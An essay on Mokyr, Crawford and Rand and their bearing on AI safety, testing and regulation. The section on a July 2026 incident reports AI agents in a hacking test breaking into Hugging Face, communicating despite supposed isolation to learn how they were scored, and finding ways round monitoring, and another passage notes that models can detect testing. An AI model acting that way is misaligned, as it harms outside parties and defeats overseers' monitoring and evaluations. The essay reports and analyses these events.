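The economist Geoffrey Hodgson admires Mokyr's book *A Culture of Growth* (2016) but thinks it relies too much on a few extraordinary people, especially Bacon and Isaac Newton. In *Culture and institutions* (2021), he asks why such people did not transform ancient Greece, or eleventh-century China, which already had movable type. He answers that reformers need institutions that support them and shocks that make others listen. Wars between European states, for example, forced governments to improve their finances and administration. He also objects to the phrase "market for ideas", because people rarely buy or sell ideas, and because science needs organised authority to decide which results to trust.

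Hodgson acknowledges that Mokyr takes institutions into account. Mokyr's latest book, *Two Paths to Prosperity*, written with Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini, compares the culture and institutions of Europe and China, according to Conversable Economist's *Interview with Joel Mokyr* (2026). The dispute is mostly about how much weight culture and institutions each deserve. It matters for AI because a writer can hope to change a culture with a book, but somebody has to build, fund and staff an institution.

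Other historians explain industrialisation by prices. Robert Allen argues that British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so machines that burned coal to save labour became profitable in Britain first. Mokyr replies that such explanations do not account for why technology kept accelerating in the nineteenth century, or why so much of the West industrialised and not only Britain. His reply is stronger on why growth lasted than on where it began. The two accounts are compatible if prices gave people a reason to invent and knowledge determined how far they could get.

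However, the evidence for any general law is thin. The Industrial Revolution began only once, and the countries that followed copied it, so they are not independent cases. Mokyr notes that the Enlightenment had reached almost all the countries that had grown rich by 1914, but he concedes that such correlations "do not constitute proof".

### What Crawford takes from Mokyr

Crawford acknowledges Mokyr's influence on his work in general. The Roots of Progress page on Mokyr's book *A Culture of Growth* calls the book "pivotal in the launch of this project". This is better evidence of influence than the resemblances to Mokyr in Crawford's writings on AI.

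Crawford also takes on a role that Mokyr describes, the "cultural entrepreneur" who deliberately tries to change what other people believe, as Bacon did. In *Announcing The Techno-Humanist Manifesto!* (2024), Crawford cites Mokyr's term for the person who gives a movement a coherent doctrine, and says he means to offer one to the progress movement. He had planned to write a comprehensive history first, as the empirical foundation for his philosophy, but decided that the need for a doctrine was too pressing. The *Manifesto* uses a lot of history, but Crawford chose the examples after he had adopted the philosophy, so they are less useful as a test of it.

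Crawford shares Mokyr's belief that progress is fragile. The Roots of Progress describes it as "not automatic or inevitable" and argues that people must believe it is possible and desirable to achieve it. In a video that the institute quotes in *Culture*, Crawford says that people came to doubt the idea of progress in the twentieth century and that this doubt slowed progress. Mokyr shares some of this worry and lists "technophobic hysteria" among the current threats to innovation. But he gives at least as much attention to nationalism, war and institutions that adapt too slowly, problems that a better attitude to technology would not solve.

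The belief that progress is fragile can support boldness about AI, because fear might stop a beneficial technology, as Crawford thinks it did with nuclear power. It can also support caution, because a serious AI disaster might destroy the public confidence that further progress depends on. Crawford takes this second danger seriously. In *Draft for comment*, a draft essay on the philosophy of safety, he writes that AI may threaten humanity's existence and calls such risks "the best argument against a naive or heedless approach to progress".

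### Crawford's history of safety

Crawford's evidence that people can make AI safe comes mainly from older technologies. The first cars had no seat belts or turn signals. Early X-ray machines had no shielding, and many technicians had to have their hands amputated. Companies sold drugs without testing or quality control. He writes on The Roots of Progress that in each case people found the causes of the accidents and introduced remedies. He sees early work on AI safety as a continuation of the later shift towards testing products before sale.

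He thinks some early warnings are unwise. People who judge a technology before they have experience of it can be too fearful as well as too careless. In the 1820s, before any passenger railway with locomotives had opened, one British commentator thought even 18 or 20 miles an hour was far too fast and hoped Parliament would set a limit of eight or nine.

Clinical trials are the most encouraging of these precedents because they let doctors establish that a drug is reasonably safe and effective without knowing how it works. Doctors compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. Trials are therefore a counterexample to the idea, which Mokyr's theory might suggest, that people must explain a technology before they can make it safe. But a trial is informative only if the drug will act in later patients as it did in the trial. The equivalent condition may not hold for AI, because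 some models, unlike drugs, can often detect when someone is testing them.

Mokyr's list of harms is less encouraging than Crawford's. *Is Technology Our Enemy?* (2025, first published in 2023) discusses "bite-back" effects, the historian Edward Tenner's term for the unintended results of an invention. Lead in petrol cured engine knock but poisoned people. The Haber-Bosch process averted the famine that William Crookes had feared, but later caused nitrogen pollution and "dead zones" in coastal waters. Mokyr says that remedies are not automatic. The people who cause the harm often have no reason to pay for a cure, so regulators or courts have to compel them. A city or a country can deal with local harms alone, but global ones require cooperation between states that may refuse it. Cars and X-ray machines mostly harmed people nearby, one accident at a time, whereas the AI risks that most worry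 pessimists would be global.

### Underwriters Laboratories and the question of who pays

Crawford's comparison of AI evaluators with Underwriters Laboratories depends on incentives too. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, explains the history in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). The laboratory began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers. Electricity was new and dangerous, and the insurers needed honest assessments because they lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want it to be safe.

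AI differs on both points. Much of the risk falls on people who neither make nor use the system, such as a company that a rogue model attacks, so customers do not demand enough safety. If developers also choose and pay their evaluators, an evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Weil compares this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when clients of credit-rating agencies could shop around for a favourable rating.

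He would rather give insurers a stake in the outcome, but he admits that insurance cannot cover the most extreme losses. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has little more reason than a paid auditor to price that risk correctly. Underwriters Laboratories is therefore a good model for ordinary accidents with AI but a poor one for the disasters that dominate the debate. Crawford's comparison accurately describes what the testers do but omits the financial arrangement that made the original testers trustworthy.

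### Does AI work ahead of its explanation?

Mokyr has come close to describing AI as a technique that works before anyone can explain it. In *Is Technology Our Enemy?* he says that many inventions are like this, which makes unexpected consequences likely. He includes AI among the recent inventions whose side effects nobody can estimate, because "we do not have anything like an epistemic base" for doing so. But he is writing about AI's effects on the world and does not discuss how the models work internally.

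Mokyr's distinction also applies well to the models themselves, although he does not make this argument. Developers know how to train a neural network. They adjust billions of numbers until it predicts text accurately, then reward it for answers that people or automatic graders prefer. This prescriptive knowledge is very effective, but developers usually cannot explain in detail why the trained network gave a particular answer, or deduce how it will act in an unfamiliar situation.

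They do have some propositional knowledge in Mokyr's broad sense. They have measured how performance improves with more data and computing power, and evaluators keep records of what each model can do and how it fails. These measurements and records resemble eighteenth-century tables of material properties, which were useful before anyone understood why materials had those properties and later gave theorists something to explain.

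Unlike progress in Mokyr's examples, progress in AI has not stalled. Models have improved very quickly although the theory is still poor, so trial and error can apparently achieve a lot when developers have enough computing power. This is bad for safety, because trial and error finds whatever raises a measured score, and a system that hides a fault may score as well as one that has none. Developers might therefore keep making AI more capable without understanding it, even though they need that understanding to make it safe.

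### Mokyr's own view of AI

Mokyr is less worried about AI than this argument might suggest. In Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr on innovation, AI, and humans messing things up* (2025), he said that he does not share the apocalyptic view and regards AI as another tool for research. He often compares it with the telescope, which craftsmen built and Galileo used to discover the moons of Jupiter. He told Aventine that it would be "rash and irresponsible" to say how AI will change things, but that he hopes it will help people cope with climate change and ageing populations. When new technology causes damage, his remedy is better science and more technology. Crawford's views on all these points are similar.

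His main fear is that institutions will adapt too slowly. He told Marketplace that earlier technologies changed slowly enough for laws and working practices to adjust, but that if change is very quick, institutions will fall behind and "societies could be in trouble". In Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr* (2025), he asks who will control AI and who will regulate it. His published Nobel lecture, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026), ends with a similar doubt about climate change and ageing. He argues that people can create the knowledge they need, but that there is no guarantee institutions will recognise the danger in time.

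IVA's *Lessons of history are almost completely useless!* (2025) reports that Mokyr, in a conversation the day before the lecture, said life today is so different that history has almost nothing to teach. His optimism in the lecture depends on the condition that "the patterns of the past hold up". He was probably exaggerating for a live audience in the earlier conversation, but anyone who argues from steam engines to AI has to show that the relevant conditions are still the same.

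One condition has clearly changed, because the dangers of AI can adapt to safety measures. A boiler does not find another way to build up pressure when it is fitted with a safety valve. Mokyr uses the term "red queen" effects for harms that do adapt. Insects and bacteria evolve resistance to the poisons people use on them, and criminals adapt their software to new defences, so that "such wars are never quite won". He expects something similar with AI because autocrats and criminals will use it. He does not consider an AI system that is itself the adversary, but bacteria are a closer precedent for that than boilers are. Medicine has saved a great many lives from bacteria, though only by continually developing new treatments, and an AI adversary could also plan, which bacteria cannot do.

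### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 shows how far learning from failure works with AI systems. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* described gaps in how OpenAI had monitored its agents in July, including training runs that nobody monitored. OpenAI (October 2026) announced in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models.

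This is much like Crawford's history of safety, but faster. Outsiders investigated and the company extended its precautions, all within about three months, whereas lead stayed in petrol for decades. The episode also fits Hodgson's view that people reform institutions after shocks that are disruptive but not devastating.

But testing before release is supposed to prevent harm, and here an accident during a test harmed an outside company. Weil points out that the worst scenarios would also involve weakened safeguards and failed containment.

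Monitoring is also a prescriptive remedy. It can help OpenAI catch an agent that misbehaves, but it doesn't explain why training produced agents that would attack another company to learn about their scores. METR's testers found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring in place in July. Engineers can close the gaps they know about, but without a better explanation of the agents' behaviour, they can't be confident that a more capable agent won't find others.

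## Ayn Rand: human life as the standard of value, and who should control AI

Crawford's claim that people should direct AI to human ends is a moral one. Deutsch's theory of knowledge and Mokyr's history are mostly about what people can do, so they give that claim little support. Rand's ethics applies to it directly, because she argues that people should judge everything they do and make by the standard of human life.

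Rand (1961), in *The Objectivist Ethics*, begins by asking why people need values. She defines a value as "that which one acts to gain and/or keep". She argues that only something with a stake in what happens can have values, and that the most basic stake is whether it continues to exist. In her view, only living things face that alternative, since an animal dies if it stops eating, while a rock can only change its form. An immortal robot that nothing could damage, she argues, would have nothing to gain or lose, so nothing could be good or bad for it. She concludes that an organism's own life is its ultimate value, and that whatever furthers that life is good for it.

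In Rand's view, plants and animals pursue their survival automatically, but humans have to work out how to survive. A hungry person wants to eat but isn't born knowing how to grow wheat. People survive by thinking, which they can choose not to do, and by producing what they need. Rand therefore takes human life as the standard of value, meaning the life proper to a reasoning being over a whole lifetime. Each person's purpose is his or her own life. This is egoism, but it excludes robbery and fraud, because she thinks rational people deal with one another as traders, by consent. She holds that nobody may be the first to use physical force, and that a government's only proper task is to protect people from it.

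### Nozick's objection and a reply

Robert Nozick, a philosopher who shared much of Rand's politics, criticised this derivation in a 1971 article, *On the Randian Argument*. One of his questions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010), was why someone who chooses to live should take their own survival as the ultimate end rather than, say, the greatest happiness of the greatest number. The encyclopedia's answer on Rand's behalf is that any other ultimate end, consistently pursued, would lead to death. This is hard to believe, since a doctor who lives for her patients has to stay alive to treat them and may well reach old age. People must be alive to pursue any end, but that does not make survival their ultimate end.

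Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen replied to Nozick in *The Personalist* in 1978. They start from the premise that life is an end in itself for any living thing. They add that every living thing is alive as a member of some kind, so the end for a human being is to live as a human being, which means living by reason. In *Neither Stoicist Nor Putnam-Wittgensteinian* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Rasmussen describes the approach as a life-based form of natural teleology, the view that living things have ends by nature.

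The reply explains why Rand's standard is richer than staying alive, but it assumes the premise that Nozick doubted, which biology does not clearly support. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, so their bodies seem to serve reproduction over survival. Den Uyl and Rasmussen have since developed their own ethics, and their *More Different Than You Think* (2024) argues that it differs substantially from Rand's.

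Other critics attack different steps in Rand's argument. Michael Huemer's *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* objects that Rand begs the question against anyone who thinks some things are good absolutely, not only good for somebody. Ole Martin Moen's *Is Life the Ultimate Value?* examines the tension between holding that morality is objective and holding that it depends on a choice to live, made before any reasons apply. Moen considers four attempts to resolve this tension, including one by Rasmussen, and finds none satisfactory.

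*Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), which defends Rand, recounts that Nozick also asked whether someone could program a machine to value things that do not affect it. Rand's example doesn't rule this out for real machines, which can break down. But for AI safety it hardly matters whether a machine's goals count as values in her sense. A chess program can win without having any stake in winning, and a system that competently pursued a harmful goal would be just as dangerous if nothing were good or bad for it.

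Crawford does not need Rand's derivation because his readers already care about human life. He can ask them to judge AI by that standard without proving that life must be the standard of value for every living thing.

### Rand's defence of industry

Rand applied her standard to technology in a lecture in Boston in November 1970, seven months after the first Earth Day. The Ayn Rand Institute's text of *The Anti-Industrial Revolution* (1971) opens with a day in the life of an office manager in 1975, after environmentalists have got their way. The law has forbidden private cars and electric stoves. The manager's wife, who once studied law, does by hand "the work of a dozen machines". Rand's reply to the environmentalists is that people cannot live as animals do, by adapting to their surroundings, and have to alter those surroundings to survive. She cites American life expectancy, which rose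 from 47.3 years in 1900 to 70.2 in 1968, and tells everyone over 30 to thank the nearest smokestack. (Much of that rise came from clean water and sanitation, which were often public works.)

Rand makes two arguments against restricting technology. The first is that discoveries in one field open up others in ways nobody can foresee, so a regulator would have to be omniscient to know what a restriction would prevent. The second is that an inventor will not spend years on a project that a committee may forbid at the end, because "an active mind will not function by permission". She accepts that smog and filthy rivers are bad for people, but regards them as technical problems. She thinks the law should forbid only specific, proved physical harm to people or their property.

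A critic in Reason's *Ayn Rand vs. Ecology* thought Rand had played down the harm from air pollution, which had already put thousands of people in hospital and killed hundreds. Rand's answer was that life without technology would be far worse. That is a good reason to keep industry, but it doesn't justify tolerating smoke that a factory could filter.

### Crawford among the Objectivists

Crawford's connection with Rand's followers is older than his blog. *STRIVECon Recap*, a student's report in The Undercurrent on a conference talk he gave in about 2015, introduces him as the founder of Free Objectivist Books for Students. In the talk, he compared Silicon Valley with Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), whose heroes are inventors and industrialists. He found five things in common, including respect for people who make things, independent thinking and unlimited ambition. He also said that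 Silicon Valley didn't have many Rand fans. Crawford still lists "Ayn Rand and Silicon Valley" among the selected talks on his personal website.

The contact continued after he turned to the study of progress. In January 2020 he appeared at Ayn Rand Con with Yaron Brook, a former head of the Ayn Rand Institute, the main organisation promoting her philosophy. The episode notes for *Ayn Rand, Progress, and Silicon Valley with Jason Crawford and Yaron Brook* (2020) list topics including progress as a human achievement and how to make Rand's ideas more mainstream. That April he was a guest on the Ayn Rand Institute's *Discussing Marc Andreessen's Rallying Cry to "Build"* (2020). On 7 July 2022 he spoke at the Objectivist Summer Conference, where, according to the Ayn Rand Institute (2022), his subject was the origins of the progress movement and how to increase its impact.

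Crawford gave away Objectivist books, which suggests that he once thought the ideas worth spreading. *If it is ever proper for man to kneel* (Crawford, 2026), published on the 250th anniversary of American independence, is his clearest acknowledgement of Rand. It quotes a 1972 speech in which she presents the founding of the United States as an answer to millennia of violence. Crawford transcribed the key passage himself and wrote that he loves it "because it is a story of progress". This shows that he openly admires Rand as a historian of liberty, but not that his view of AI comes from her.

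### Enlightened egoism

The ethics Crawford stated in his 2024 debate with Clara Collier are better evidence. In Collier and Crawford, he says that he is neither a utilitarian nor an altruist. He rejects a single sum of welfare that everyone ought to increase, and holds that each person has values of their own. People share some of these values, including health, happiness and life itself, because they are all the same "particular kind of biological entity", so the values are not wholly arbitrary. He thinks cooperation, peace and trade are good because people have much in common and can make deals that benefit both sides. He calls this "a kind of enlightened egoism". He supports progress because he wants to live in a world that has it, and wants the same for everyone he cares about, now or in the future.

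Almost every part of this has a counterpart in Rand: self-interest as the starting point, values based on human biology, trade as the model for dealing with other people, and the rejection of altruism. He does not name her here, and philosophers have defended egoism since antiquity, but he had handed out Rand's books and probably got his version from her. His version is looser. He speaks of each person's "utility function", an economist's term for what someone prefers, while Rand denies that a preference is a value merely because somebody has it. He also does not claim, as Rand does, that all of morality comes from the alternative of life and death.

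The *Manifesto* is harder to attribute to Rand's influence. A summary of one chapter, on Crawford's author page at Freethink, presents progress as a grand project that offers meaning, requires virtue and calls on builders to create wonders. Rand wrote in a similar spirit about Apollo 11, which she called "an achievement of man in his capacity as a rational being". But the book's central principle, that technology is good because it promotes human well-being, could equally have come from Steven Pinker. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker's goal is human flourishing, which includes life, health, happiness, freedom and knowledge, and he does not appeal to self-interest. Collier noticed that Crawford argues for progress in the same impartial way, by pointing to how much it has done for human beings in general. Pinker's humanism would therefore explain most of the argument. It explains the heroic tone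 less well, because Pinker distrusts hero worship, and it does not explain the egoism at all.

### What the standard implies for AI

By Rand's standard, AI is good only so far as it serves human lives. This rules out the view that very intelligent machines would be worthy successors to humanity. Some outcomes in which everybody survives also fail this standard, such as the nature reserve run by AI overlords that Collier described. People there might be healthy and even content, but Rand says she does not mean "a merely physical survival", and they would not be supporting themselves by their own thought and work.

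Rand's ethics also sets a demanding standard for ordinary use of AI. She describes people who live by imitating routines that others discovered, and says they survive only because somebody else chose to think. Someone who accepts whatever an AI recommends would be in much the same position. This gives Crawford a reason beyond efficiency to want people to manage AI rather than just receive what it produces. A humanist who valued only health and happiness might see nothing wrong with people just receiving it.

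Egoism also gives nearly everyone a reason to avoid a catastrophe, since a developer who caused human extinction would die too. The reason is weaker for harm that would come after the developer's death, unless he cares about people who will still be alive, and it doesn't apply to anyone who does not want to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of a suicide bomber. If morality binds only those who choose to live, and choosing death is not immoral, Rand's theory can't easily explain why the bomber does wrong. A similar problem arises with someone who wants to use AI for mass murder and expects to die in the attack.

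### Risks that one developer imposes on everyone

A developer who does want to live may still take too much risk, because the gains from a powerful AI system would go largely to its owners. A founder who accepts a small chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for enormous wealth also imposes that chance on billions of people who never agreed to it.

Competition makes this worse. Suppose five companies each plan to release a system with an independent 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The combined risk is about 4.9 per cent. If only one company holds back, the risk falls to about 3.9 per cent, but that company bears the whole commercial loss. All five might therefore go ahead even if they would all prefer that nobody did.

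Rand denies that the interests of rational people conflict, as long as nobody wants what they have not earned. She could say that an AI developer who risks strangers' lives is taking something he has not earned, and so is not acting in his rational self-interest. But this reply comes close to making her theory true by definition, because any self-interested choice that harms others then counts as irrational. It also wouldn't stop the developer, so in practice the strangers would need protection from the law.

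Rand allows the law to act against danger as well as harm. The Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Pollution* (1986) reprints a passage in which she says the law can hold a man responsible if it is proved that he "creates a physical danger or harm to others" beyond his own property. A government that followed her principles could therefore treat a sufficiently dangerous AI project as a form of force and stop it before anyone died. Whether it could do so would depend on the standard of proof. Courts know from many crashes that drunk drivers are dangerous, but nobody can collect statistics on human extinction. Damages after an extinction would be useless, since no one would be left to pay or receive them.

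The law also cannot forbid every risk, because driving a car or flying a plane puts other people in some danger. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that people may sometimes prohibit a risky activity if they compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. For AI, this is more helpful than Rand's rule because it does not require proof that the activity would have caused harm. But it leaves open how large a risk must be to justify a ban.

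Rand's treatment of climate change shows the danger of demanding too much proof. In the 1970 lecture she quoted *Newsweek* on the greenhouse effect, the warming caused by carbon dioxide in the air, and dismissed it as the sort of thing that "bears the name of 'science' today". She had some excuse, because the magazine also reported a rival prediction of a new ice age. But the warming was real, and a government that waited for proof would have acted decades too late. Her argument from omniscience also applies to developers. If nobody can foresee all the consequences of a new technology, a developer can't know that it is safe any more than a regulator can know that it is dangerous. It makes sense to give the inventor the benefit of the doubt mainly when people can correct a mistake afterwards.

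### Crawford on regulation

In the debate with Collier, Crawford says that AI, like any new technology, creates risk, and that people should actively identify and reduce it. He wants thorough testing before release, monitoring of models in use, and plans like responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits in advance to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. He also wants society to be better protected against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI causes them. For pandemics, he suggests monitoring wastewater, developing vaccines faster, and using tools such as SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA.

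He opposes new government agencies for AI, especially any that would have to approve systems before release or require proof that they are safe. He also opposes licensing advanced chips, computing clusters or training runs, and tracking them worldwide, which he thinks would require a frightening expansion of surveillance.

Crawford's objection to approval agencies matches Rand's point about inventors who must beg for permission, but it may not come from her. In the same debate he calls the progress community "Hayekian", after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners can never gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Crawford also departs from Rand's view that technology can be stopped but not restricted. He says that people "can and should steer what technologies are created", although he thinks it is hard to know in advance which ones will do more good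 than harm. He also worries that talk of steering easily turns into calls to halt.

Crawford doesn't say who should make companies carry out the testing he wants. If testing is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide can skip it. If a law requires it, some public body has to decide what counts as a thorough test and what happens to a model that fails. That is much of the work of the agency he opposes. Collier suggests that competent regulators can be good for an industry, citing aviation, and Crawford does not answer that point.

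### Objectivists and other friends of growth

Objectivist organisations are much more dismissive of the danger than Crawford. The description of the Ayn Rand Institute's 2023 podcast *Threats to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* calls the campaign to pause AI development irrational and fears of doomsday arbitrary. Objectivists call a claim arbitrary if it is made without evidence, and hold that nobody has a duty to consider it. The speakers also thought a "singularity", or runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely because AI lacks human conceptual understanding. That argument looks weaker after the mathematical proofs of 2026. The Atlas Society, a rival Objectivist organisation, takes a similar position in *The AI Doomsday Cult*.

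Objectivists do recognise some dangers. The Ayn Rand Institute's April 2026 episode *Marketing AI without Empowering Resentment* treats misuse as a special problem, separate from what it calls invalid regulatory concerns. But in June 2026, the Institute's *From Sanders to the Trump White House* criticised a White House order to block access to Anthropic's newest models and listed "fear-mongering about security" among its topics. That order was far narrower than a ban on superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human).

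People who favour growth can therefore agree on the value of technology and still disagree completely about a pause or a ban. Collier says that many people who worry about AI are at heart "temporarily embarrassed techno-optimists", who want more progress in nearly every other field. An egoist who thought superintelligence had a one-in-ten chance of killing her could support a ban for the same reason she supports vaccines, while someone who thought the danger imaginary would see the ban as an attack on the people who make her life better. Both share Rand's standard of value, but that standard does not determine which estimate of the danger is right.

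It also does not specify how many people should share control. For Rand, the people who create and own an AI system should control it, so long as they do not use force against others. Crawford's image of humanity as a board of directors requires control to be spread much more widely. In the June episode, the Ayn Rand Institute's speakers also criticised Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for an AI wealth fund. A public fund could give ordinary people a share, but Rand would have regarded it as theft if it relied on taxes or compulsory transfers of stock. If AI came to do most productive work, her politics would leave people who own none of it dependent on the owners' goodwill, which conflicts with her ideal of independence.
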